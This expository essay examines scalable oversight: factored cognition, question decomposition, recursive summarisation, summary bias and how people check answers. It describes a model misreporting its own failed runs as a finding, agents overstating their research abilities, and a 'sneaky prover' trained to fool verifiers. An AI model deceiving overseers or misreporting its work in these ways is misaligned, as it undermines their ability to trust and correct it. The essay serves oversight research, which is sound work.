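In Ought's experiments, which used trees of questions, participants at first split up tasks in order to complete them, but any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree. As Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains, the team switched to "factored evaluation", in which people split up the job of judging an answer that someone else has produced. For example, a participant would decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to a request to list all the nouns in a sentence, rather than write the list. Checking an answer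 is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and a verdict on which answer is better can serve directly as a training signal.

In the 2019 experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question also received an honest and a dishonest answer, and a new judge had to choose between them. This continued until a judge could decide without asking another question. Nobody could lie about what the review contained, so the process could end with quotations from it.

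These trees also grew too large. After more than two months, one had 42 sub-questions and still no verdict, and 22 people had worked on it. If every judge used all six questions, a tree would reach 42 sub-questions in two levels (6 + 36). Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of splitting questions as they tried to win, but their strategies mostly suited the rules of that game. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

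In the next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought fixed the shape of the tree in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by a few quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review saw one step each. Some rated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations, and others rated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed.

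| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Seeing an argument helped, but the extra level of subclaims may have added nothing. Ought says it cannot tell from the results whether the two kinds of tree differ, and some judges of the larger trees had more text to read. The figures are also inflated, because the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data. With two other settings they report, the larger trees reached only 59% and 55% accuracy, while a judge who rejected every claim would have scored 51%.

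The rule that every step must pass explains part of the trouble. The larger trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges pass each step of a sound argument 81% of the time, independently, they will accept about 42% of sound arguments, which matches the observed rate. Ought hoped to move on to trees with five levels, which would have about 150 steps at the same rate of branching. To accept 90% of sound arguments of that size, judges would have to pass each step more than 99.9% of the time. A more lenient rule would let judges be less accurate on each step, but it would also let more false claims through.

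The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and many mistakes came from missing context in short quotations. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the critic called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers but meant immature adults. Scattered remarks in the rest of the review made this clear (one character is a college graduate), but no short quotation could. More generally, according to Ought, a claim can look more than 60% likely given the quotation alone and less than 10% likely given the whole text.

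Some true claims failed for a similar reason. In one review, a paragraph about the small cruelties that a character, Ruth, endures clearly shows that the critic admired the film, but the critic doesn't say so in any single sentence.

This was a favourable test in some ways, since Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments and picked claims that suited a two-level tree. But the steps were often too complicated for the judges, and the experts made mistakes in the arguments. Better-trained people and larger trees might have done better. The experiment shows that a lot can go wrong in a tree with four steps, but it cannot show that larger trees would fail.

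### Language models that split questions

Language models made it possible to test decomposition on thousands of questions. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) used questions that draw on two separate passages. For example, "What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" splits into a question about each man.

The researchers had no training examples of hard questions split well into simple ones. For each hard question, they searched a collection of 10 million simple questions for two that resembled it but differed from each other. They trained a model on these rough matches to turn hard questions into simple ones. A second model answered the simple questions, and a third used those answers to answer the original question.

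On a version of the test with misleading extra passages, the score rose from 65.2 to 76.2 out of 100. On the standard version, it rose from 77.0 to 80.1. The score measures how much the words in each answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

A further trial suggests that the sub-questions helped mainly by finding relevant sentences. When the final model received the sentences containing the sub-answers but not the sub-questions, it scored 80.2, which matched its score with both. When it received the sub-questions without any answers, its score did not improve. Even sub-questions drawn at random, with names from the original question swapped in where possible, raised the score on the harder version from 65.2 to 70.9. Finding relevant sentences would help the official with a file of several thousand pages, but it is closer to a good search than to dividing up a judgement.

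Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured the drawback of limited context on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One of their examples is whether Scooby-Doo, the cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. They compared three ways for a model to reason about such a question. In the first, the model reasoned step by step in ordinary prose. In the second, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in one continuous text, such as what kind of dog Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. In the third, which is closest to factored cognition, separate calls to the model answered the sub-questions without seeing the original question.

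| How the model reasoned | Correct answers | Final answer changed after researchers inserted a mistake | Effect of misleading hints on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Separating the calls lowered accuracy by about four percentage points but made the written steps a better guide to how the model reached its answer. When the researchers put a mistake into the ordinary prose, the final answer usually stayed the same, so the model apparently relied little on what it had written. It relied more on the sub-answers. Misleading hints, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, also did less damage when they were left out of the calls that answered the sub-questions.

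This may be a good trade-off for an overseer, because checking steps that don't affect the result is of little use. However, the model dated from the time of Claude 1.3, and the questions were short enough for it to answer most of them without decomposition. The size of the trade-off could be quite different for current models, or for questions they cannot answer directly.

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a method that splits problems repeatedly and allows sub-problems to depend on each other. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites Sandoval and Rushing (2025) for a version of factored cognition in which people answer sub-tasks in separate workspaces and a model learns to copy and extend their reasoning. In another variant, the model handles the sub-tasks it is confident about and passes the rest to human raters.

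### Steering a task through small choices

Decomposition can also help people work out what they want. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied people without technical training who ask a model to build a website. Such a person might begin with a one-sentence request for a recipe-sharing platform. The model divides the request into a tree of smaller decisions about the site's functions, rules and design. At each point the user picks or ranks a few options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". The system records the choice and revises the rest of the tree to fit. A model then writes a detailed list of requirements before anyone writes code.

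The researchers tested this on 37 requests based on real websites. Using a description of each site, they measured what share of its requirements appeared in the finished document.

| Model writing the document | No questions to the user | Free conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

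The tree of choices performed best with every model, but by very different margins. The paper's headline gain of 54% is for Gemini compared with free conversation, which did worse than asking the user nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the gain was 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and less than 4% for Claude.

A language model simulated nearly all the non-expert users by answering from the target description, so the simulations didn't include users who change their minds or misunderstand their own wishes. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the documents again came closer to the target as that person made more choices.

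The choices also depended on one another, whereas factored cognition ideally uses independent sub-questions. In a separate comparison on the site's core functions, offering simple options instead of open questions improved the score by 4.7%, while a version that also carried earlier choices forward improved it by 11.7%. The later questions were better because they took the earlier answers into account. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may also carry an early misunderstanding forward and settle on the wrong goal.

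They then trained the model that asks the questions, rewarding it for getting fewer "don't care" replies from the user. Its average score rose slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6%. On the three parts of the document that the training had not covered, the average fell from 50.0% to 48.7%, although it rose a little when GPT-5 was used for the other roles. Adding a reward based on the target description worked better, but a task nobody can judge has no such description.

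This kind of tree would suit the value questions in the transit example. The official could work through concrete choices about delay, noise and cost, and end up with much clearer priorities than they could have written down at the start. However, they are the authority on those priorities but not on whether the tunnel will flood. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether small steps let people judge facts they do not understand.

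### Problems that seem to need one mind

The main objection to factored cognition is that some thinking works only when one person holds the whole problem in mind. An experienced planner may look at a map and see that both designs put the main interchange in the wrong place, without being able to say which smaller questions led there. Design problems are often like this. The cheapest way to relieve a crowded station may be to change the timetable, but someone asked only to estimate the cost of a larger station has no reason to think of timetables. Real teams deal with this by talking constantly, until each member knows a good deal about the others' work.

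Questions that depend on learned concepts may also be hard to break into easier ones. A physicist who has spent years on field theory has concepts that make the next problem look simple. A newcomer with 15 minutes can get a definition of supersymmetry from an assistant, but understanding it may depend on ten other definitions, each of which depends on more.

The experiments give this objection some support. Ruth's paragraph conveyed admiration only as a whole, the 41 programmers needed an overview to find their bug, and a language model became less accurate when separate calls answered its sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues themselves accept that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

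One of their replies is that the group can be inefficient as long as it does better than a single copy of the model. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can learn from them, and the next group starts from a higher level. A 10% gain in each round would more than double performance in eight rounds. But if the gain halved each round, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. Gains could shrink this way if each round solved the parts of a problem that split easily and left the rest.

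Another reply is that the trained model, which answers in one step, may develop its own intuition for the whole problem, as a planner does. This answers the complaint about efficiency well, but it helps less with problems that the group gets wrong. If short quotations consistently hide the critic's admiration, the group will answer that the critic disliked the film, and a model trained on those answers will learn the same mistake as part of its intuition.

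The copies can also work one after another, so a long train of thought need not be split into parts that run side by side. People who worked this way in the relay spent much of their time catching up. Models have an advantage here, because they can read ten pages of notes in seconds, and a copy of the same model is likely to understand the notes in the same way as the copy that wrote them. But this helps by giving each copy more of the context, and a copy with enough context is doing something quite like ordinary long thinking. Its piece of work may then be no easier for a person to check than the whole.

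Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often do much better than individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of a model would not have. This is reasonable evidence that many large tasks can be divided. It is weaker evidence that people can divide them into pieces small enough for someone to do without knowing anything about the rest, because members of an organisation usually know what the larger task is.

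For tasks that do not split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) suggests dividing the supervision by expertise, so that no expert has to judge the whole answer. Each expert gives a "complementary label", which rules out one possible answer without saying which is right. For example, a specialist in tunnels could rule out one diagnosis of a transit system's problems without knowing the correct one.

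### When models do the splitting

When Ought ran its experiments, people had to find good ways to split questions, which was hard. Ought trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to split estimation questions like the one about the frog, but its steps matched people's only 15% of the time. Models now often plan and delegate on their own. MIT EECS's *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* describes DisCIPL, a system in which a large model writes a program that directs smaller models to produce parts of an answer. The program can impose exact rules, such as requiring eight words in each line of a poem.

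*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that use more computation on each answer, compares ways of splitting a problem that people design with ways that use a model's help. A fixed plan designed by people suits familiar processes, such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing software, and gives more consistent results, but it cannot adapt to the particular case. For a proposed rail line through a floodplain, for example, a model can add a sub-question about drainage that no standard checklist contains.

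This removes much of the work that overwhelmed Ought's participants and makes large trees practical, but it does not ensure that a person can follow the result. Ought's 2022 *Factored Cognition* tutorial distinguishes process-based systems, in which people understand the steps and supervise them directly, from outcome-based systems, in which developers train the whole system on its final results. A model trained on results will learn to split tasks in whatever way scores well. Its sub-tasks may be vague, overlapping or full of shorthand, as long as the copies that receive them can still complete them.

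In iterated amplification, the overseer's way of splitting questions and combining replies defines a good answer. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable model would eventually help with both jobs, and it would then also help decide what counts as a good transit system. If the model's tree of sub-questions has six branches on cost and none on how the plan affects people who cannot drive, the official could confirm that every answer is correct and still approve the wrong design. The official would do better to write down the main considerations before looking at the model's tree, and then ask about any that are missing.

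## Can a summary let people judge what they have not read?

Answering a question takes just as much reading after it is split into parts. If the official gives each sub-question about the rail line to a copy of the model, the copies still have to read several thousand pages, and the official sees only what they report. Amplification therefore depends on whether a person who has read a summary can judge about as well as someone who has read everything.

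### Reaching the same verdict

A summary is good enough for oversight if the overseer would reach the same verdict from it as from the full material. An accurate and well-written summary can fail this test by leaving out a fact that would have changed the overseer's mind. Whether it passes also depends on the question. A page on passenger numbers may be enough for an official to decide how long a station's platforms should be, but it won't be enough to choose which design to build.

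Suppose that after reading the whole file, the official would give the rail line 5 points for speed and 4 for capacity, and take off 6 for cost, 2 for noise and 2 for the loss of a street market. The total is −1, so the official would choose the buses. If the official instead reads a summary with only the three largest considerations, the total is +3 and the official chooses the rail line. Every sentence in the summary is true, and the summary leaves out the least important considerations first, as most people would when shortening a text.

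The summary has to give reasons that the official can weigh, as well as lead them to the verdict they would reach from the full file. A model that could predict that verdict might write only "the rail line is better", and the official would then have judged nothing and have no way to notice a wrong prediction. The summary should also leave the official about as confident as the full file would. If they would be nearly undecided after reading the whole file, a summary that makes the choice look easy has misled them, even if it favours the right design.

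### Summarising a book in layers

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise whole books under the supervision of people who had not read them. The books were mostly fiction and averaged more than 100,000 words. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words, each. The model summarises each passage, which the researchers call a task at height 0. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group at height 1. This leaves about 20 summaries. The program joins those in groups of up to eight for the model to summarise, and the process repeats until one summary covers the book, usually at height 3. Most steps shorten the text by a factor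 of five to ten.

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as will fit. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, it also has the latest summaries of the pages before them.

People supervised one step at a time. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries and chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the summarising model further. Every step is the same kind of task, so a single model could learn them all. Training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, plus the summary that joined them, worked about as well as training on the whole tree.

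The method saved a lot of time. People took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single step of the method. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, people could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

Part of the saving came from letting people judge each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. Above the bottom level, this text was other summaries. Someone who approved the summary of a whole book had therefore confirmed that it matched the few summaries directly beneath it, and had to trust that those matched the book. The researchers wanted people to consult the original when the lower summaries were confusing or contradictory, but put this off because their models could not take in enough text and it would have made the raters' task harder.

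This is close to iterated amplification with a fixed rule for splitting the task. The researchers left out distillation, so no model learned to summarise a whole book in one step.

### What the book summaries lost

For its final test, OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) used the 40 most popular books of 2020, all too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which the paper describes as similar to the average human-written summary. Another 15% or so scored 5, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any single step, because errors from every level ended up in the final text.

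The most common fault was confusion between characters. In one poor summary of the novel *In an Instant*, a crash kills a girl called Mo, but two paragraphs later she watches her mother at a wedding. In the novel, Mo's friend Finn is the one who dies. A careful reader can tell that something is wrong without opening the book. But the same summary mentions the death of a boy called Oz and leaves out Bob, the family friend who tricked him and whom the police arrest for negligent homicide. Nothing in the summary hints at this omission, so a reader asked who was to blame for Oz's death would probably answer "nobody".

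Some summaries included minor events but left out the main one. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, for example, never mentioned his presidency. Other errors occurred because the model lacked context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The passage alone did not make this clear, and the model described it as a marriage proposal.

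Wu and colleagues also note that summaries of separate passages can miss a pattern spread across them, however well the model reads each one. A novel may contain many small signs of resentment that together form one of its main themes, though each is too minor for a chapter summary. Likewise, forty reports in the transit file might each mention a one-minute delay to a different bus route. Each copy of the model would be right to omit the delay from its summary, and the official would never learn that the rail line slows down the whole network.

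Nonfiction was easier to summarise. All six nonfiction books were among the eleven with the highest average ratings, which is encouraging for summarising planning files. GPT-3 was also weak by today's standards. Current models can read a whole book at once, so they don't need a tree to summarise it and should make fewer mistakes of the *Pride and Prejudice* kind. But the official still can't read the whole file, so a tree remains useful for checking the summary.

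### Following a claim to its source

Suppose the top summary includes the claim that the rail line would carry 40,000 passengers a day. In a tree of the usual size, the official looks for this figure in the three or so summaries directly below, then in the seven or so below the one that contains it, then in about ten passage summaries, and finally reads the passage itself. The official therefore reads about 20 short texts and one page instead of 200 passages. Wu and colleagues claim this advantage for relatively isolated facts. A statement such as "most residents support the plan" might draw on thirty passages in different parts of the file, so the official would have to follow many branches to check it.

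The official has no lead to follow when a summary omits something important. If the model left a warning about floods out of its summary of a passage, no summary higher up will contain the warning either, and the official would have to find the passage without knowing there was a warning to look for. Reading passages at random works only if omissions are common. If 20 of the 200 passages contain something important that the tree has lost, reading ten at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of them. If only one passage does, the chance is 5%.

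Omissions near the top are easier to catch. The summaries at height 1 total about 3,000 words, so the official can read them all in a quarter of an hour and see whether the final version leaves anything out.

### When the text is an argument

A summary of an argument can change the reader's verdict without getting any fact wrong, whereas a plot summary mainly needs the right events in the right order. Ten sentences on the rail line's speed and two on its cost make a case for building it, even if all twelve are true. Wording also matters, because "the line breaks even if the city grows by 2% a year" gives a different impression from "the line loses money unless the city grows by 2% a year". If the summary leaves out the condition about growth, the official has no reason to ask about it.

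Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models drop this kind of limit. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific papers or abstracts. They looked for summaries that applied a result to a whole category instead of the people studied, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

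In one case, researchers found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for these patients. The summary left out the length of the trial, which a doctor would want to know when deciding whether to prescribe the drug for five years.

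The table gives results for six of the newer models on 100 medical abstracts. "Broadened" means the summary had a general conclusion where the abstract had a limited one, and "narrowed" means the reverse.

| Model | Broadened | Narrowed | Broadened when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 2% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 3% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 3% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | 5% | Not tested |
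| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | 2% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 3% | 8% |

The errors nearly all go in one direction, so they would not cancel out for someone who read many summaries. Shortening a text tends to remove its qualifications, but it doesn't have to broaden the conclusions. An older model, Claude 2, broadened the conclusions of 10 of 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 13. Summaries of full-length medical articles that experts had written for other doctors were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

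Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely with most models, and roughly doubled the odds of one across the whole study. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero cut the odds by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that these broad conclusions may come from training on human ratings, if raters prefer confident answers that seem to apply widely, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, having people rate summaries without reading the source could make the problem worse.

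Their strict measure counts a change from "coffee did not result in more irregular heartbeats" to "coffee does not increase" them as a generalisation, even though the evidence may sometimes justify the broader claim. Peters replies, in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that a generalisation can look harmless or even helpful until the reader notices that it has changed the meaning. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may behave quite differently.

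Summaries do much better in tests of whether the source supports each statement. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 model-written statements about the contributions of 50 scientific papers. They found 91.7% fully supported and the rest partly supported. When models summarised papers at several lengths, the versions contradicted each other in at most 0.4% of cases. Very short summaries may be less dependable. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that they varied greatly in length and could be harder to read than the paper's own abstract.

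These findings are compatible with those of Peters and Chin-Yee, because an annotator who checks a summary's statements one by one is not looking for what is missing. A list of a paper's contributions can be entirely true and still omit that the new method failed on half of the data.

### Picking out the main findings

Even if every statement in a summary is accurate, the summary may cover the wrong things. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models, including two of the strongest available. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the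 key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own summaries.

A summary can mislead an overseer even when its figures are correct. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, but someone who read only the write-up would have formed a false belief about the tested models, and could have discovered the mistake only by looking at the settings.

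GPT-6 Astra was reporting on its own work, which may call for extra caution. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that AI agents trying to invent a new training technique achieved at most 15% of the gains from a recent human-invented technique. They warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise" about its ability to automate such research.

All of these tasks involved more than summarising. A model might select information much better if it received a finished file and a precise question, such as which facts would most change the choice between rail and buses. But the official in the transit case often needs the model to work out what matters, because they don't know the file well enough to ask a precise question.

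### Links, rival summaries and reading tests

One remedy is to link each claim to the passage or data behind it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Such links let a reader quickly catch an invented or garbled figure. The links would not have exposed GPT-6 Astra's mistake, because the 22% would lead to a file in which 22% of the runs had failed.

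Linked quotations can mislead too. Wu and colleagues report that the model sometimes chose an excerpt that misrepresented a character. Similarly, Ought's judges thought a film critic's "brats" meant teenagers. Developers can also show people the evidence without any verdict from the model, which researchers have tested on fact-checking.

Links do little about omissions, but a second summary might help. One copy of the model could use the file to write the best honest case for the rail line, and another could do the same for the buses. Each would have a reason to include what the other left out, so the official would no longer have to guess where to look for omissions.

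Ought's experiment with film reviews, in which a second expert added opposing quotations, offers only weak evidence that such quotations help judges. Judges accepted few false claims with the quotations, but they accepted none when they saw the claims alone, so general caution may explain the result better than the quotations do. Rival summaries can also leave out a flaw that both sides share. If an official is choosing between two designs that both put the main interchange in the wrong place, neither side gains by mentioning it. The official could ask for another summary that argues against both designs, though copies of one model may all overlook the same problem.

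Overseers can also test a summary before relying on it. Someone who knows the source writes questions about it, and others try to answer them from the summary alone. Wu and colleagues did this informally with 100 questions about books and film scripts. They could answer 10 from the final summaries, and another 12 partly or by inference. When they ran the whole tree again with the question included at every step, they could answer 29, and another 8 partly. Some questions seemed to be about a different book, so both counts are probably too low. The improvement suggests that the official should give the model the question before it reads the file, rather than ask for a general summary. However, each new question then requires another pass through the file.

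These tests need material that was not in the model's training data. GPT-3 answered questions about the books extremely well without a summary, presumably because it had been trained on them. In another trial, the researchers renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, including the villain Voldemort. The model still wrote "Voldemort" where the text had only "you-know-who". A model that has learned the usual arguments about rail lines could likewise fill gaps with points that this city's file does not contain.

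The most direct test is to give some officials the full file and others the summary, and compare their verdicts. Officials who read the full file will also disagree, so the benchmark should be how often they agree with each other. In the book study, raters who had read the same book agreed almost 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. If officials who read the full transit file agree with each other 80% of the time, those who read a good summary should agree with them about as often.

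If a full reading takes 50 times as much work as an ordinary judgement, as it did for the books, then making such a comparison for one item in 50 doubles the total work. That may be worth the extra work for a single transit decision. But when the material is an entire field of research, such as the safety research that developers might want a model to condense, no one could read it all to provide the comparison.

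## When can people check an answer they could not have found?

Nobody can read a whole field of research, but someone who has read very little of it can still check one well-chosen point, such as the contradiction about the connecting bus route in the transit file. This works when an answer is much easier to check than to find.

### Factoring a number

Take the number 8,633. To find its factors by trial division, you try the prime numbers in order. The first 23, from 2 to 83, all leave a remainder. The 24th is 89, which goes into 8,633 exactly 97 times. Someone who receives the answer "89 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. (To confirm that neither factor splits further, they would also divide each by 2, 3, 5 and 7.)

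The gap between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as the numbers grow. If the two factors are ten-digit primes, trial division could take up to 455 million attempts, but anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper in 100 small steps. There are faster methods than trial division, and a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on who is searching and what tools they have.

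It also depends on what the answer says. One multiplication proves that 8,633 has factors, but no single multiplication can prove that 8,641 has none. (Short proofs that a number is prime do exist, but they take more mathematics to follow.)

### The link to P versus NP

Computer scientists study a general form of this gap as the question of P versus NP. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the set of problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check quickly. "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" belongs to NP, because 89 is such evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP. If every problem in NP were also in P, a computer could quickly find any answer it could quickly check.

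Most researchers think the reverse is false, but nobody has yet proved it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the field had seen this conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list, but there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log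 n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

Arguments for the gap between finding an answer and checking it therefore cannot rest on that hypothesis. In practice, the refutation has not narrowed the gap. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm also does not help with problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

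Amplification doesn't depend on either conjecture. Both describe how the work grows as problems grow without limit, whereas the official has one file and one week. The official needs a model that can find this particular answer and a way to check it in that time. A proof that P ≠ NP would provide neither, and many of the official's questions have no short piece of evidence to check.

### What different checks establish

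Overseers can check insights in several ways, and some of these ways settle much more than others.

| Kind of insight | How the official might check it | What the check establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker on a proof that the signals never let two trains onto the same stretch of track | The property holds in every case the mathematical description covers | Whether the description matches the real railway |
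| Code or experiment | Run the passenger forecast again with slower population growth | What the forecast gives for that input | Other inputs, and whether the forecast's method is sound |
| Prediction | Wait for next month's passenger figures from a similar line | Whether the model was right this time | Whether it was lucky, and whether it can see thirty years ahead |
| Quotation | Look up page 212 | The file contains those words | Whether they are true, and what the surrounding pages add |

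Running code is a very good way to expose mistakes, since a single crash shows that the program has a fault. A run without a crash is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a fault that affects one input in a million will escape 10,000 random tests 99% of the time. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, describes an advantage of formal proof, which is that it also covers the odd cases nobody thought to test.

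Predictions build up evidence gradually. Suppose the official thinks a model is equally likely to understand transit, in which case it would get 90% of yes-or-no predictions right, or to be guessing, in which case it would get 50% right. One correct prediction raises the chance that the model understands transit from 50% to 64%, and five in a row raise it to 95%. This calculation only works if the official sees every prediction. If 32 copies of a model guess, on average one will get five in a row right, and a developer could show the official only that copy.

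### Answers that come with quotations

Two early systems attached evidence to ordinary answers so that people could check them. *WebGPT* (2021), which Christiano and Beth Barnes had suggested, gave a version of GPT-3 a web browser so that it could cite the pages behind its answers. It was trained on human demonstrations and comparisons, as Wu and colleagues' model for summarizing books had been.

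GopherCite, a DeepMind system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), split the checking between a program and people. The model put its quotations in a special format so that a program could confirm each one matched its source word for word. People then judged whether the quotation supported the answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to choose among candidate answers, to train GopherCite further, and to make the system decline to answer when no candidate scored well.

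The program's half of the check covers only whether a quotation is real, and no invented quotation can pass it. The other half depends on people who see an extract without its context, which is how genuine quotations misled Ought's judges. Neither half checks whether the source is right. If a consultant's forecast on page 212 is wrong, the official can confirm that the model quoted it accurately and still believe a false number.

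### Training models to write solutions that others can follow

A quotation can support a single fact, but the answer to a harder problem usually rests on several steps of reasoning. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make those steps harder to follow, because nothing in the reward depends on whether anyone can read them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this on school mathematics problems by training three models against one another:

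1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The process then repeats with a verifier trained on the latest solutions. Suppose a bus carries 48 people, a third of them get off and ten more get on. A sneaky solution might give a third of 48 as 18 in the middle of a fluent sentence, and arrive at 40 passengers instead of 42. A verifier trained on this trick will give lower scores to solutions that don't set out the division clearly, so the helpful prover does better if it writes 48 ÷ 3 = 16 as a separate step.

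During training, the helpful prover solved more problems correctly and the verifier became harder to fool. People who checked solutions under a time limit also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although the training had used only a small model in their place. This is encouraging for amplification because it suggests that developers can make work easier for people to check without paying people to check all of it.

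But people became *less* accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because they had not trained against its tricks as the verifier had in every round. A developer using this method ends up with one model whose work is easier to check and another that is better at deceiving people, and has to be sure which one is answering. The training also needs problems with known answers to teach the verifier which solutions are correct. For harder questions, the hope is that the model will still write clearly.

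Training a model to be legible can also make it less accurate. A prover that must convince a small verifier has to give up correct solutions the verifier cannot follow. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many answers people can use. Suppose a model trained only for correctness solves 95 of 100 problems and people can confirm 60 of its answers, while a model trained for legibility solves 88 and people can confirm 80. An overseer who acts only on confirmed answers should prefer the second model.

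### A proof found in three days

With a formal proof, a person does not need to follow the steps. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A long argument in ordinary prose, by contrast, can contain a mistake even when every step looks right.

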